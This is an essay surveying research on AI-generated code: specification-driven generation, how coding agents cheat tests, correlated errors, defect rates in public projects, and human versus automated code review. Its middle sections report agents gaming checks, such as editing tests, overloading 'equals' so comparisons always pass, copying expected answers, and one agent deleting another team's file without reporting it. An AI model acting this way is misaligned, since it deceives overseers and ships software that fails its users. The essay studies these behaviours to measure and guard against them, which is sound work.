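Adding structure to a specification may help even where adding rules doesn't. In *LLM-Assisted Repository-Level Generation with Structured Spec-Driven Engineering*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models write the main logic of three existing systems from different kinds of specification. They repeated each attempt ten times and ran 119 to 134 tests on each system. Adding a formal model of the system's data to a plain-language description greatly improved the results. In one version of a contract-management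 system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's code passed none of the tests with the description alone, about 80% with the data model added, and 99% when given-when-then examples then replaced the description.

However, 49% of the errors were calls to functions that didn't exist. The data model helped partly by showing which functions the rest of the program offered, so it reduced guessing about the code more than about what users wanted. The given-when-then examples didn't help consistently, and on another system they lowered Claude's score from 73% to 26%.

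The ten attempts often differed widely too. Given a plain description of the other version of the contract system, Claude passed 48% of the tests on average, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Some attempts must have come close to working while others failed almost completely, all from the same specification. Feng and colleagues still saw large differences when they set the models' randomness to zero.

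### Why a model may pass the test and miss the intent

A team can respond to this variation by running tests and rejecting whatever fails, but tests rarely cover a whole specification. When Garg examined the source code of two generated banking services, one departed from its 20-rule specification in 11 places and the other in 10, and the test suite missed some of these defects. A model can also learn to pass the tests without following the specification.

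This happens because developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software scores the result, often by running tests, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 1,000 times. In 980 attempts it tries to solve the problem, and 196 of these programs pass. In the other 20 it finds the expected answers and copies them into the program, and all 20 pass. Every passing program gets the same score, so the training reinforces both methods. Copying becomes more common because it succeeds every time, while trying to solve the problem succeeds only one time in five.

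Researchers call this reward hacking. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, acknowledges that the industry has no general solution to it. To study its effects, Anthropic trained a large model on many of the company's own training tasks that had loopholes, without its usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating. The model learned to exploit the loopholes.

Instructions can also lead a model to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 pre-registered experiments with six leading models, in which agents worked on problems with a shared record of their team's submissions. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Many programming teams give their agents much the same instruction.

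*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour in the models of the time by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For the refund, the specification might require $6.77 in May while the test checks for $6.67. No program can satisfy both, so any agent that passes must have violated the specification, and the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

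Some agents edited the tests. Others used subtler methods such as operator overloading, in which a program redefines what a symbol means. For example, an agent can redefine "equals" so that a comparison with the expected answer always succeeds. The wording of the prompt, the agent's access to the tests and the feedback it got all affected how often it cheated. The measure is strict, since an agent might follow the test because it believes the specification is out of date. But it should still report the conflict, because otherwise nobody will learn that the software doesn't do what they asked for.

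### How often current agents cheat

More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios that Gray Swan describes as ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

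| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than faked programming tests. Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of built software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, yet it would have passed a test that measured only the free space.

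A team therefore can't use these figures to predict how often an agent will fake a test in the team's own code base. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble everyday programming. The estimates are also imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly luck. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

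Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be luck. Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so how far a team can rely on passing tests depends heavily on the model it uses. Astra's rate of 0.8% would still matter for a team that accepts a lot of unread code. If that rate held in ordinary work, a team that accepted 1,000 changes a month would get about eight in which the agent had cheated.

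### When the code and the tests share a mistake

An agent that never cheats can still misunderstand the request. Suppose one model writes the refund program and its tests, then judges whether the program is ready for release. If the model assumes a month has 30 days, its tests and verdict will probably depend on the same assumption.

The danger depends on how often such mistakes coincide. Suppose the program, the tests and the verdict each have a 10% chance of relying on the 30-day month. If the mistakes are independent, all three contain the error in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. If the tests and the verdict always share the program's assumption, all three contain it in 10% of cases, 100 times as often.

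Long before generative models, engineers addressed this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams independently write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 0.03% of inputs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), people worked separately from one specification, but a substantial share of their programs' failures still coincided, more than chance would explain.

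Programs written separately can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. In a refund program, for example, the 31st of the month is a hard input for anyone who thinks of months as 30 days long. Suppose each program has a 10% chance of failing on the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest, so that it fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two such programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the inputs, or one in 10,000, whereas independent failures would coincide on only one in a million. More generally, if p(x) is the chance that a program fails on input x, the chance that two programs both fail is the average of p(x)². This is at least the square of the average of p(x), and equals it only if every input is equally hard.

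*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the experiment with programs from five agent systems and 23 models in three programming languages. It finds that groups of versions are more reliable on average than single programs. This can happen even if the versions don't fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail on 1% of inputs, half of these failures are common to all three, and the rest never overlap. A majority vote then fails on 0.5% of inputs, which is half the rate of a single program but about 17 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

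Like Monperrus's comparison of two programs, a vote also can't reveal a gap in the specification that every version fills in the same way.

Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They agreed more often when they came from the same developer or had the same basic architecture, and when they were more accurate. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but another model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

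Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The risk remains for a team using one model to check another, because both models could make the same plausible mistake, such as assuming that every month has 30 days.

### Hidden scenarios and different models

Supporters of checking behaviour can reply that one model doesn't have to do everything. StrongDM hid its scenarios from the coding agents, and a team can also use a model from another developer to write the tests or judge the results.

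Hiding the tests makes it harder to copy the answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. The agents could read and edit the test files, but the researchers held back a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling them. These hidden tests added very little to the researchers' ability to detect cheating. A model acting as a judge was highly effective at detecting it in clear cases.

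Failing a hidden test is poor evidence that an agent cheated, because the agent may have made an honest mistake. This matters less for hidden scenarios, because a team deciding whether to release the program can reject it either way. The more important limit is that a hidden scenario can itself be wrong. If the person or model that wrote it also assumed a 30-day month, the faulty refund program will pass.

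Using models from different developers should reduce this overlap, given what *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found, but probably won't remove it. A team also can't assume that two programs will fail differently just because their code looks different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes this point about earlier research, which measured how varied generated programs were but not whether they failed independently.

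Separate agents may also influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A team that wants independent checks should therefore keep even rejected cheats out of the records its agents share.

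An experiment could show how much hidden scenarios and different models help. Researchers would collect several hundred realistic requests that each leave out one important detail, such as the length of a month. The person who needs the software would write down the intended answer beforehand, and no model would see it. One model would then write all the programs. For each program, the researchers would get four sets of tests from different sources:

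- the same model in the same conversation
- the same model in a new conversation
- another developer's model
- a person who knows the intended answer

Each source would supply the same number of tests, because otherwise one might do better only by having more of them. The researchers would also repeat the experiment with the tests visible to the coding agent, to separate cheating from shared misunderstanding. The main result would be the share of wrong programs that pass all the tests from a given source, reported separately for each source.

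Such an experiment needn't be very large. If 40% of wrong programs passed tests by the same model and 25% passed tests by another developer's model, about 150 wrong programs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The person's tests would show how much of the remaining risk comes from information that none of the models had. If nearly all the wrong programs that passed the tests by the other developer's model failed the person's tests, adding more models would help little, and the team would do better to ask someone for the missing information, such as how long a month is.

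## How many defects does generated code carry, and how long do they last?

Researchers have counted defects in generated code in laboratory tests and in public code bases, and the results seem to conflict. In the laboratory, models often write insecure code for about half of the tasks or more. In public code bases, generated code looks roughly as sound as code that people wrote, and sounder on some measures.

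### Tasks with a trap

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, write 1,689 programs for situations where a security mistake was likely. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable. That version of Copilot is long obsolete, but later tests use much the same method. Researchers choose tasks that a model can complete with either secure or vulnerable code, and count how often the code is vulnerable.

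Veracode, which sells code security tools, runs one of the largest series of such tests. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, the model in each task completes a function from a comment describing what it should do, and Veracode's own static analysis tool scans the result for known flaws. The prompts don't mention security. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, from July, gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, compared with 55% in the first report.

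The rates behind that average vary widely by type of flaw. Models avoided cross-site scripting in only 15% of the tasks that tested for it. This flaw can arise when a program inserts a user's text into a web page unchanged. If a company's staff read customers' reasons for cancelling on such a page, a customer can submit code instead of a reason, and it will run in the browser of any employee who opens the page. Models avoided SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, in 83% of tasks. They passed 87% of the tasks on cryptography but only 12% of those on log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records.

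The overall score therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A test with equal numbers of tasks on these four flaws would average 49%, and one with only SQL injection and cryptography tasks would average 85%. None of these figures, including Veracode's 56%, measures the share of all generated code that is secure.

Veracode gave the models the same tasks, so their scores can be compared directly. Of the 11 new models in its July report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, while six scored between 50% and 53%. The 56% average includes older models, so it would change slowly even if new ones were improving, but the new models' scores also suggest little progress on this kind of task. According to the announcement *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer*, Veracode tested the models without the agent software that lets a model run and revise its code. Stronger models have come out since. Veracode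 gains if customers worry about generated code, and its advice includes buying its own products.

### Programs that work and still let an attacker in

A scanner can raise false alarms, so attacking the running program gives better evidence. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write backends, the parts of web services that run on the company's computers, for 392 tasks that paired 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. They tested whether each program worked and then ran attacks that experts had written. In the published results, the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a working program in 62% of tasks, and on average the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

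Agents now do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that an agent wrote the 28 backends in each of two Python frameworks, for a total of 56 programs. Without any reminder about security, 47 programs worked, and 34 of those (72%) withstood the attacks. With a reminder written to match the attacks, the secure share of working programs rose to 88%, but only 40 programs worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 34 to 35. The samples are small, but they show why a benchmark should score function and security together, since a program can withstand attacks without doing its job.

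Tasks from existing projects give worse results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 186 such tasks for *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026) and found that 79.3% of the agents' working solutions were insecure. Endor Labs, another seller of code security, publishes newer models' scores on similar tasks, all involving code that once needed a security fix. It tells the agent to follow good security practice, but not that there is a vulnerability to avoid. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026), Haynes reports that 67 of Claude Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions (43%) were secure, compared with 32% for its predecessor, Fable 5.0. OpenAI's models improved by a similar amount, from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42% for GPT-6 Astra.

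These gains suggest that Veracode's flat average doesn't hold for agents working on real code. Some of the improvement could come from memorization, because the original fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs checks for signs of this and leaves some tasks out of its scores.

One of the tasks shows why ordinary tests miss such flaws. When the compiler for Vyper, a programming language, copied certain lists, it stored the new length before the contents, so a later check failed to block access beyond the end of the list. The repair reversed the two steps. Haynes points out that if someone swapped them back, every functional test would still pass.

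*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 150 real vulnerabilities across seven programming languages. It removes the code around each vulnerability, so that an agent has to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Reviewers edited every specification until both the vulnerable and the repaired versions satisfied it, just as both a sound program and a faulty one could satisfy the refund request.

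In one task, the agent writes a service that attaches storage by running a system command. The specification describes what the command must do, but not how the program should start it. If the program pastes a user's text straight into the command line, an attacker can add a second command, such as one that deletes files.

Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Taking more steps didn't make an agent's code more secure. Agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see which records.

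| Test | Task | Security check | Result for a recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Complete a short function | Static analysis | 68% secure (GPT-5.5) |
| BaxBench scenarios, 2026 runs | Write a small backend | Attacks on the running program | 72% of working programs secure |
| Haynes | Change a real project | Tests from the original repair | 43% of working solutions secure (Fable 5.1) |
| Wu and colleagues | Rebuild part of a real project | Attacks on the running program | 25% of all tasks working and secure (Fable 5) |

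These benchmarks show that a working program may well be insecure, which matters most to teams that accept code because it works. None of them shows that models write less secure code than people. Wu and colleagues kept a vulnerability only if the original code failed their security test, so the original code scores zero on their benchmark by design. They also favoured vulnerabilities with long repairs in large projects.

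### Counting defects in public projects

For ordinary work, the largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which studied 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. A commit is a set of code changes that a developer or agent saves together. The study included only commits with an explicit trace of one of five AI assistants, such as an agent's account name or a line crediting the agent as co-author.

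To find the issues a commit introduced, the researchers ran static analysis on the versions of each changed file from before and after the commit. They matched the warnings that appeared in both versions, allowing for lines that had moved, and attributed a warning to the commit only if it was new and fell on a line the commit had changed. To see whether an issue lasted, they scanned the latest version of the file for the same warning in similar surrounding code.

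| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Share of commits with such an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and structure | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 9.1% |

Most of the 484,366 issues are minor, such as unused variables. About 82% of the correctness issues are names that the code uses but never defines. In an Intel camera library, for example, Copilot used a constant without defining it. Commits with any correctness issue have more than 17 on average, so these mistakes are less widespread than the total suggests.

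Two of the researchers checked a sample of the issues by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. Static analysis also misses many real defects. No standard rule warns against dividing by 30, so the faulty refund program would count as clean.

Liu and colleagues found security flaws in 1.7% of commits, while models made security mistakes 44% of the time in Veracode's laboratory tests. Both figures could be right, because the laboratory tests contain only tasks where a model could make a security mistake, and many commits in real projects offer no such opportunity. If one commit in 25 offered one (an invented figure) and models made a mistake in 44% of those, just under 1.8% of all commits would have a security flaw. People may also have corrected or rejected some of the worst code before it reached the project.

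Liu and colleagues didn't compare these commits with human ones. They argue that a reliable comparison group is hard to build, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Their figures therefore can't show whether AI made the projects worse. In their data, AI commits removed slightly more style and structure issues than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they removed.

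Of the issues that could be tracked, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. The others weren't all repaired, because an issue also counts as gone if someone deletes the file. The share that remained didn't fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% for those three to six months old, 19.4% for those six to nine months old and 22.8% for older ones. The oldest issues were about as likely to remain as the newest, so most issues that disappear may do so early, while the rest may stay for a long time. But the age groups may differ in their tools and projects, which makes them hard to compare. In one popular project, a maintainer took 42 days to fix a variable that the agent Devin had used without defining. In another, a web request that Devin added in December 2024 without a time limit is still there and could leave the program waiting forever.

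### Comparisons with human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated code with human-written code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They identified the AI-generated code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and working out which function or file each comment referred to. They then matched it with code of similar length, in the same language, written in the same project before its first known use of AI.

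The AI code triggered 10.04 warnings per thousand lines in the scanner CodeQL, against 13.56 for the human code. But about half of the human code's warnings, and 45% of the AI code's, concerned unused or ineffective code. Without these, the gap narrows to roughly 5.6 against 6.6. The rates of high-risk warnings were almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.52.

Over the following 90 days, people changed the AI code more often than the human code and were slightly more likely to make a commit labelled as a fix. Developers who credit a model in a comment may also be more careful than average, which would make AI code look better.

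Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used a census of 180 million repositories to compare how often developers reverted, or completely undid, commits by AI agents and by humans. Developers reverted 1.1% of commits by the agent Claude Code and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, which made Claude Code's rate 32% lower. The reduction was even larger for another agent, Aider, but developers reverted OpenHands' commits 34% more often than human ones.

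For every commit in which a person fixed a bug, Khosravani and Mockus also checked who had made the previous change to the same file. If an agent makes 30% of a project's commits and its work is as faulty as everyone else's, we might expect it to have made about 30% of these earlier changes. Claude Code had made a third of the number expected from its share of commits, OpenHands 38% and Aider 56%. Taken at face value, this suggests that agents cause fewer bugs than people.

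Relying on this result would be unwise. The measure leaves out mistakes that the agent repairs itself. If an agent maintained half of a project's files and people maintained the other half, with equally many bugs in both, the agent would appear to cause none, because people would fix only the bugs in their own files, where every earlier change was human. The data also lack 15% to 46% of later commits, so the change that the researchers saw as the previous one often wasn't. Khosravani and Mockus call this their weakest evidence on quality.

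In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the common worry that teams accept generated code quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the lines written by AI agents and 34.5% of those written by people. Within the same project, a line that was still unchanged had a 17% lower chance of being changed at any given time if an agent had written it.

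This result depends on giving every pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues illustrate why that matters with a made-up project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the project's lines but only 1% of its pull requests. When they weighted every line in their real data equally, the agents' advantage could easily have been chance.

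Copilot and OpenAI's Codex accounted for most of the advantage in how long generated code lasted. Devin's code lasted about as long as human code, and the sample included only 31 pull requests from Claude Code. Generated and human code also showed no difference in the first two weeks. The data give limited support to the claim that generated code lasts longer, and none to the claim that it is disposable.

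### Is surviving code sound, or has nobody revisited it?

Liu and colleagues treat an issue that stays in the code as a problem someone will have to fix later, while Rahman and colleagues treat a line that stays as evidence against the worry that agents' work is disposable. The 30-day refund program would do well on almost every measure in these studies, because it triggers no warning, nobody reverts it, and its lines stay unchanged until someone notices that customers are getting the wrong amount.

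Rahman and colleagues tried to check whether agents' code survived only because its defects take longer to appear. If so, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes that people eventually make to agents' code than of those they make to human code. They classified commits by keywords in their descriptions and found that 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code. The difference is small and could be due to chance.

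That is mildly reassuring, but counting bug fixes misses defects that nobody has found. The study followed some lines for only five months, while Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years. Lines may also survive because they are in a part of the project that developers rarely change. About 36% of the lines from Copilot, Codex and similar agents were in test files, which developers change less often, against 24% of human lines. Allowing for this and for each file's history reduced the agents' advantage from 17% to 12%.

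Another study, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (cited by Rahman and colleagues), found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests were followed within 30 days by one that fixed something, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Agents may make more mistakes, or the people who use them may check the results sooner. Repair records can't show which, because they include only defects that someone looked for and found.

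### A fairer comparison

A randomised experiment could separate them. Several large projects would randomly assign tasks from their ordinary work lists to either a coding agent or a programmer working without AI, so that teams couldn't give agents the easy tasks. Every change would go through the project's usual tests and review, and the researchers would record what those checks rejected.

Independent examiners would then spend the same time looking for defects in each accepted change, without knowing who wrote it. They would read the code, attack it and test it against what the requester intended. The researchers would rate the severity of each defect and count defects per task rather than per line, since an agent may use more lines than a person for the same job. They would also follow the code for at least two years and note when its users or maintainers discovered each defect. Because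 the examiners would have checked every change, the researchers would not mistake code that nobody had revisited for sound code.

The experiment would have to be large because serious defects are fairly rare. If 5% of human changes had one and the true rate for agents were a third lower, the researchers would need about 2,300 accepted changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding a third group of programmers who use agents as they normally do would show how much human supervision helps.

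### Fewer defects per change, more defects in total

Even if agents made fewer mistakes per change, the software could end up with more defects. Suppose a team made 1,000 changes a month before it used agents, and 3% of them had a defect. With agents, the rate falls to 2%, but the team makes 2,000 changes a month, so the number of new defects rises from 30 to 40 a month.

A team that makes k times as many changes must cut its defects per change to 1/k of the old rate to keep the total number of defects from rising. If it makes twice as many changes, it must halve the rate. If it makes eight times as many, which matches the increase in code per engineer that Osmani reports at Anthropic, it must cut the rate by 87.5%.

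The number of defects in the software at any time also depends on how long each one lasts. When the number of new defects per month and their average lifetime are steady, the total is the product of the two. If defects last six months, 30 new ones a month means 180 in the software, and 40 a month means 240. But if agents also help the team find and fix defects in four months on average, 40 a month means only 160, fewer than the original 180. In this case, Martin is right that bugs matter less when tools can repair them, provided that someone or something finds the bugs.

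In the projects Liu and colleagues studied, the number of AI commits rose from 56,955 in the period between nine and six months before the end of the study to 147,979 in the last three months. The number of issues per commit stayed almost the same, at about 1.6, so the number of new issues rose by a factor of 2.7. The number of issues still in the code grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026.

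## Can human and machine reviewers find the defects?

Code review could stop many defects before they enter a code base. It also spreads knowledge through a team, but to decide whether people must keep reading generated code, the team mainly needs to know how many defects human reviewers catch and whether a model would catch as many.

### Why people may miss mistakes in generated code

Programmers who change an unfamiliar program by hand have to understand it first, because otherwise the change probably won't work. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that coding agents remove this safeguard. An agent's change has often passed its tests before anyone reads it, so a reviewer who wrongly believes they understand it can approve it. Spinellis thinks this is a serious risk because people tend to overestimate how well they can explain things, which psychologists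 discovered by asking students how devices such as sewing machines and can openers work.

Spinellis also argues that errors are harder to spot in generated code than in code written by people. Human programmers forget steps, misapply rules and get overloaded, and a colleague who thinks about the problem differently has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. A model writes whatever is likely to come next, so its code looks plausible even when it is wrong. People also trust automated systems too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They accept bad suggestions and overlook whatever the system left out. Stack Overflow (2026) similarly says that logic errors can look like reasonable code until someone works through them.

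Spinellis draws on general psychology and doesn't cite an experiment in which reviewers looked for the same faults in generated and human code. Human errors can look plausible too. A programmer who believed that refunds use a 30-day month would write the same line as the model. The argument about the missing safeguard is stronger, because it applies whatever the errors look like.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) provides some older evidence of overconfidence. It analysed how 47 people handled five programming tasks that invited security mistakes. One task was to write a function that opened files only inside a certain folder. Checking that the path starts with the folder's name isn't enough, because a path can contain two dots that lead back out. The 33 people who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote insecure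 code more often than the other 14 on four of the five tasks, and they were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

About 85% of the participants were students, and Codex is long obsolete. An earlier experiment with programs in C was inconclusive, and Perry and colleagues' own C task gave mixed results. Professionals now seem warier. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Such doubt is less worrying than overconfidence, but a reviewer who doubts a change may still approve it.

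### When people start from a machine's review

A model could help by showing reviewers where to look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs. They asked each developer to review three programs, one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one with a review that listed every planted problem. They told the developers that a model had written this last review.

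The developers kept 89% of the issues in GPT-4's review and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Without help, they looked in a much wider range of places. When they started from GPT-4's review, they reported more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they reported did not increase. Neither GPT-4's review nor the one that listed every planted problem saved them time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

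A current model would find more of the serious problems than GPT-4 did. But the developers narrowed their attention even when they were given the complete review, so a better model may not prevent that narrowing. If a machine points out four of the five faults in a change, a human reviewer may be less likely to notice the fifth. As a precaution, reviewers could write their own comments before they see the machine's, though the experiment didn't test this.

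Human and machine reviews can complement each other. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, had GPT-4 Turbo review files on which people had made 447 useful comments. The model made about 10% of the points those people had made. It also made 1,189 other comments, and about 40% of the ones the researchers sampled were meaningful. The model therefore probably made around 475 valid points that the human reviewers hadn't, and around 700 that weren't worth making.

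### More changes than people can read

Reviewers also need enough time. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the economists could compare recent adopters with firms that hadn't yet adopted them. The November 2026 version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

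| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed work items | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

At the firms in the study, reviewers took longer and commented more. Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and increased review labour by 43.4%. Woodruff had just published an essay claiming that most teams respond to the increased volume of code by approving it without a proper look, but withdrew the claim after reading the study.

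The result for bug reports is encouraging. If each developer submits 35.7% more pull requests and bug reports per developer stay the same, reports per pull request fall by about 26%. However, people can only report bugs they notice. Woodruff adds that the study has no data on outages, and that firms that pay to have their engineering measured may be more disciplined than most.

Firms can't easily shorten the delay by hiring, because people already familiar with the code do 82.8% of the reviews. Developers also don't want to do much more reviewing. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which they ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, suggests how much such human bottlenecks matter. AI tools raised commits by 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

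*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average size of a change that a person submits at Meta has grown by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer by 51%. Together these figures imply about 3.1 times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much. Some large groups have thousands of changes waiting.

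In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all generated code before accepting it. But 58% said they understood what a change was for without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Teams that want to read only the risky code may struggle to identify it, because 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Only 22% said their organisations track how many defects get past review, so most would find it hard to tell if their reviewers were getting worse. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and gains if human reviewers seem overwhelmed, but Chen and Stratton's data at least confirm the delays.

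### Handing review to machines

In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The practice is less common in public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 84% of the AI-reviewed pull requests, the same product had written and reviewed the code. These counts are minimums, and people may have reviewed the changes as well. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) warned that using the same product for both tasks could reinforce a provider's biases, which fits the evidence that related models tend to make the same mistakes.

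Meta's RADAR system accepts some code changes without human review. It excludes certain code from the start, including code covered by financial reporting law. For most of the rest, a statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in live software, and RADAR accepts only changes below a set risk. A language model then reads the code and must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person.

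RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted about 331,000. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and incidents were 50 times rarer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't show that RADAR caused the differences, because the changes it handles were safer to begin with. One setting they use to illustrate their risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the flagged changes cause incidents at (60/10) ÷ (40/90), or 13.5, times the rate of the rest, before accounting for any difference in review. RADAR is good evidence that a company can identify many low-risk changes, but much weaker evidence about whether a model reviews as well as a person.

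*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already replace human reviewers. Part of its evidence is that agents went from solving under 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, to over 70% in about two years. But each SWE-bench task starts with a description of something that needs fixing, while a reviewer has to work out whether a change contains a bug at all.

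### How CRBugBench tests a reviewer

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 tasks that tests this ability directly. Each task is based on a real bug from one of 98 public projects. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the team merged the change into the code base. In the other half, the team merged the change with the bug in it, and someone reported and fixed the bug later.

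For the later bugs, the researchers had to work out which change had introduced each one. They searched the project's history for the commits that had last touched the lines the repair altered or deleted, then chose the pull request responsible for the largest share of those lines. Suppose a pull request in January adds the refund program with its 30-day month, and in June a developer replaces the 30 with the real length of the month. The replaced line dates from January, so the January pull request becomes the task.

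This method can trace a bug to the wrong change, such as one that only renamed something on the faulty line. A model therefore checked each match, and the researchers dropped those that looked wrong. They also examined a random sample of 40 bugs from both halves themselves and judged 37 valid.

Each agent received a snapshot of the project with the proposed change and its description, but no later history. The researchers restricted internet access and didn't tell the agent that there was a bug. The agent wrote a list of comments, ranked by severity, and three models voted on whether each comment described the known bug.

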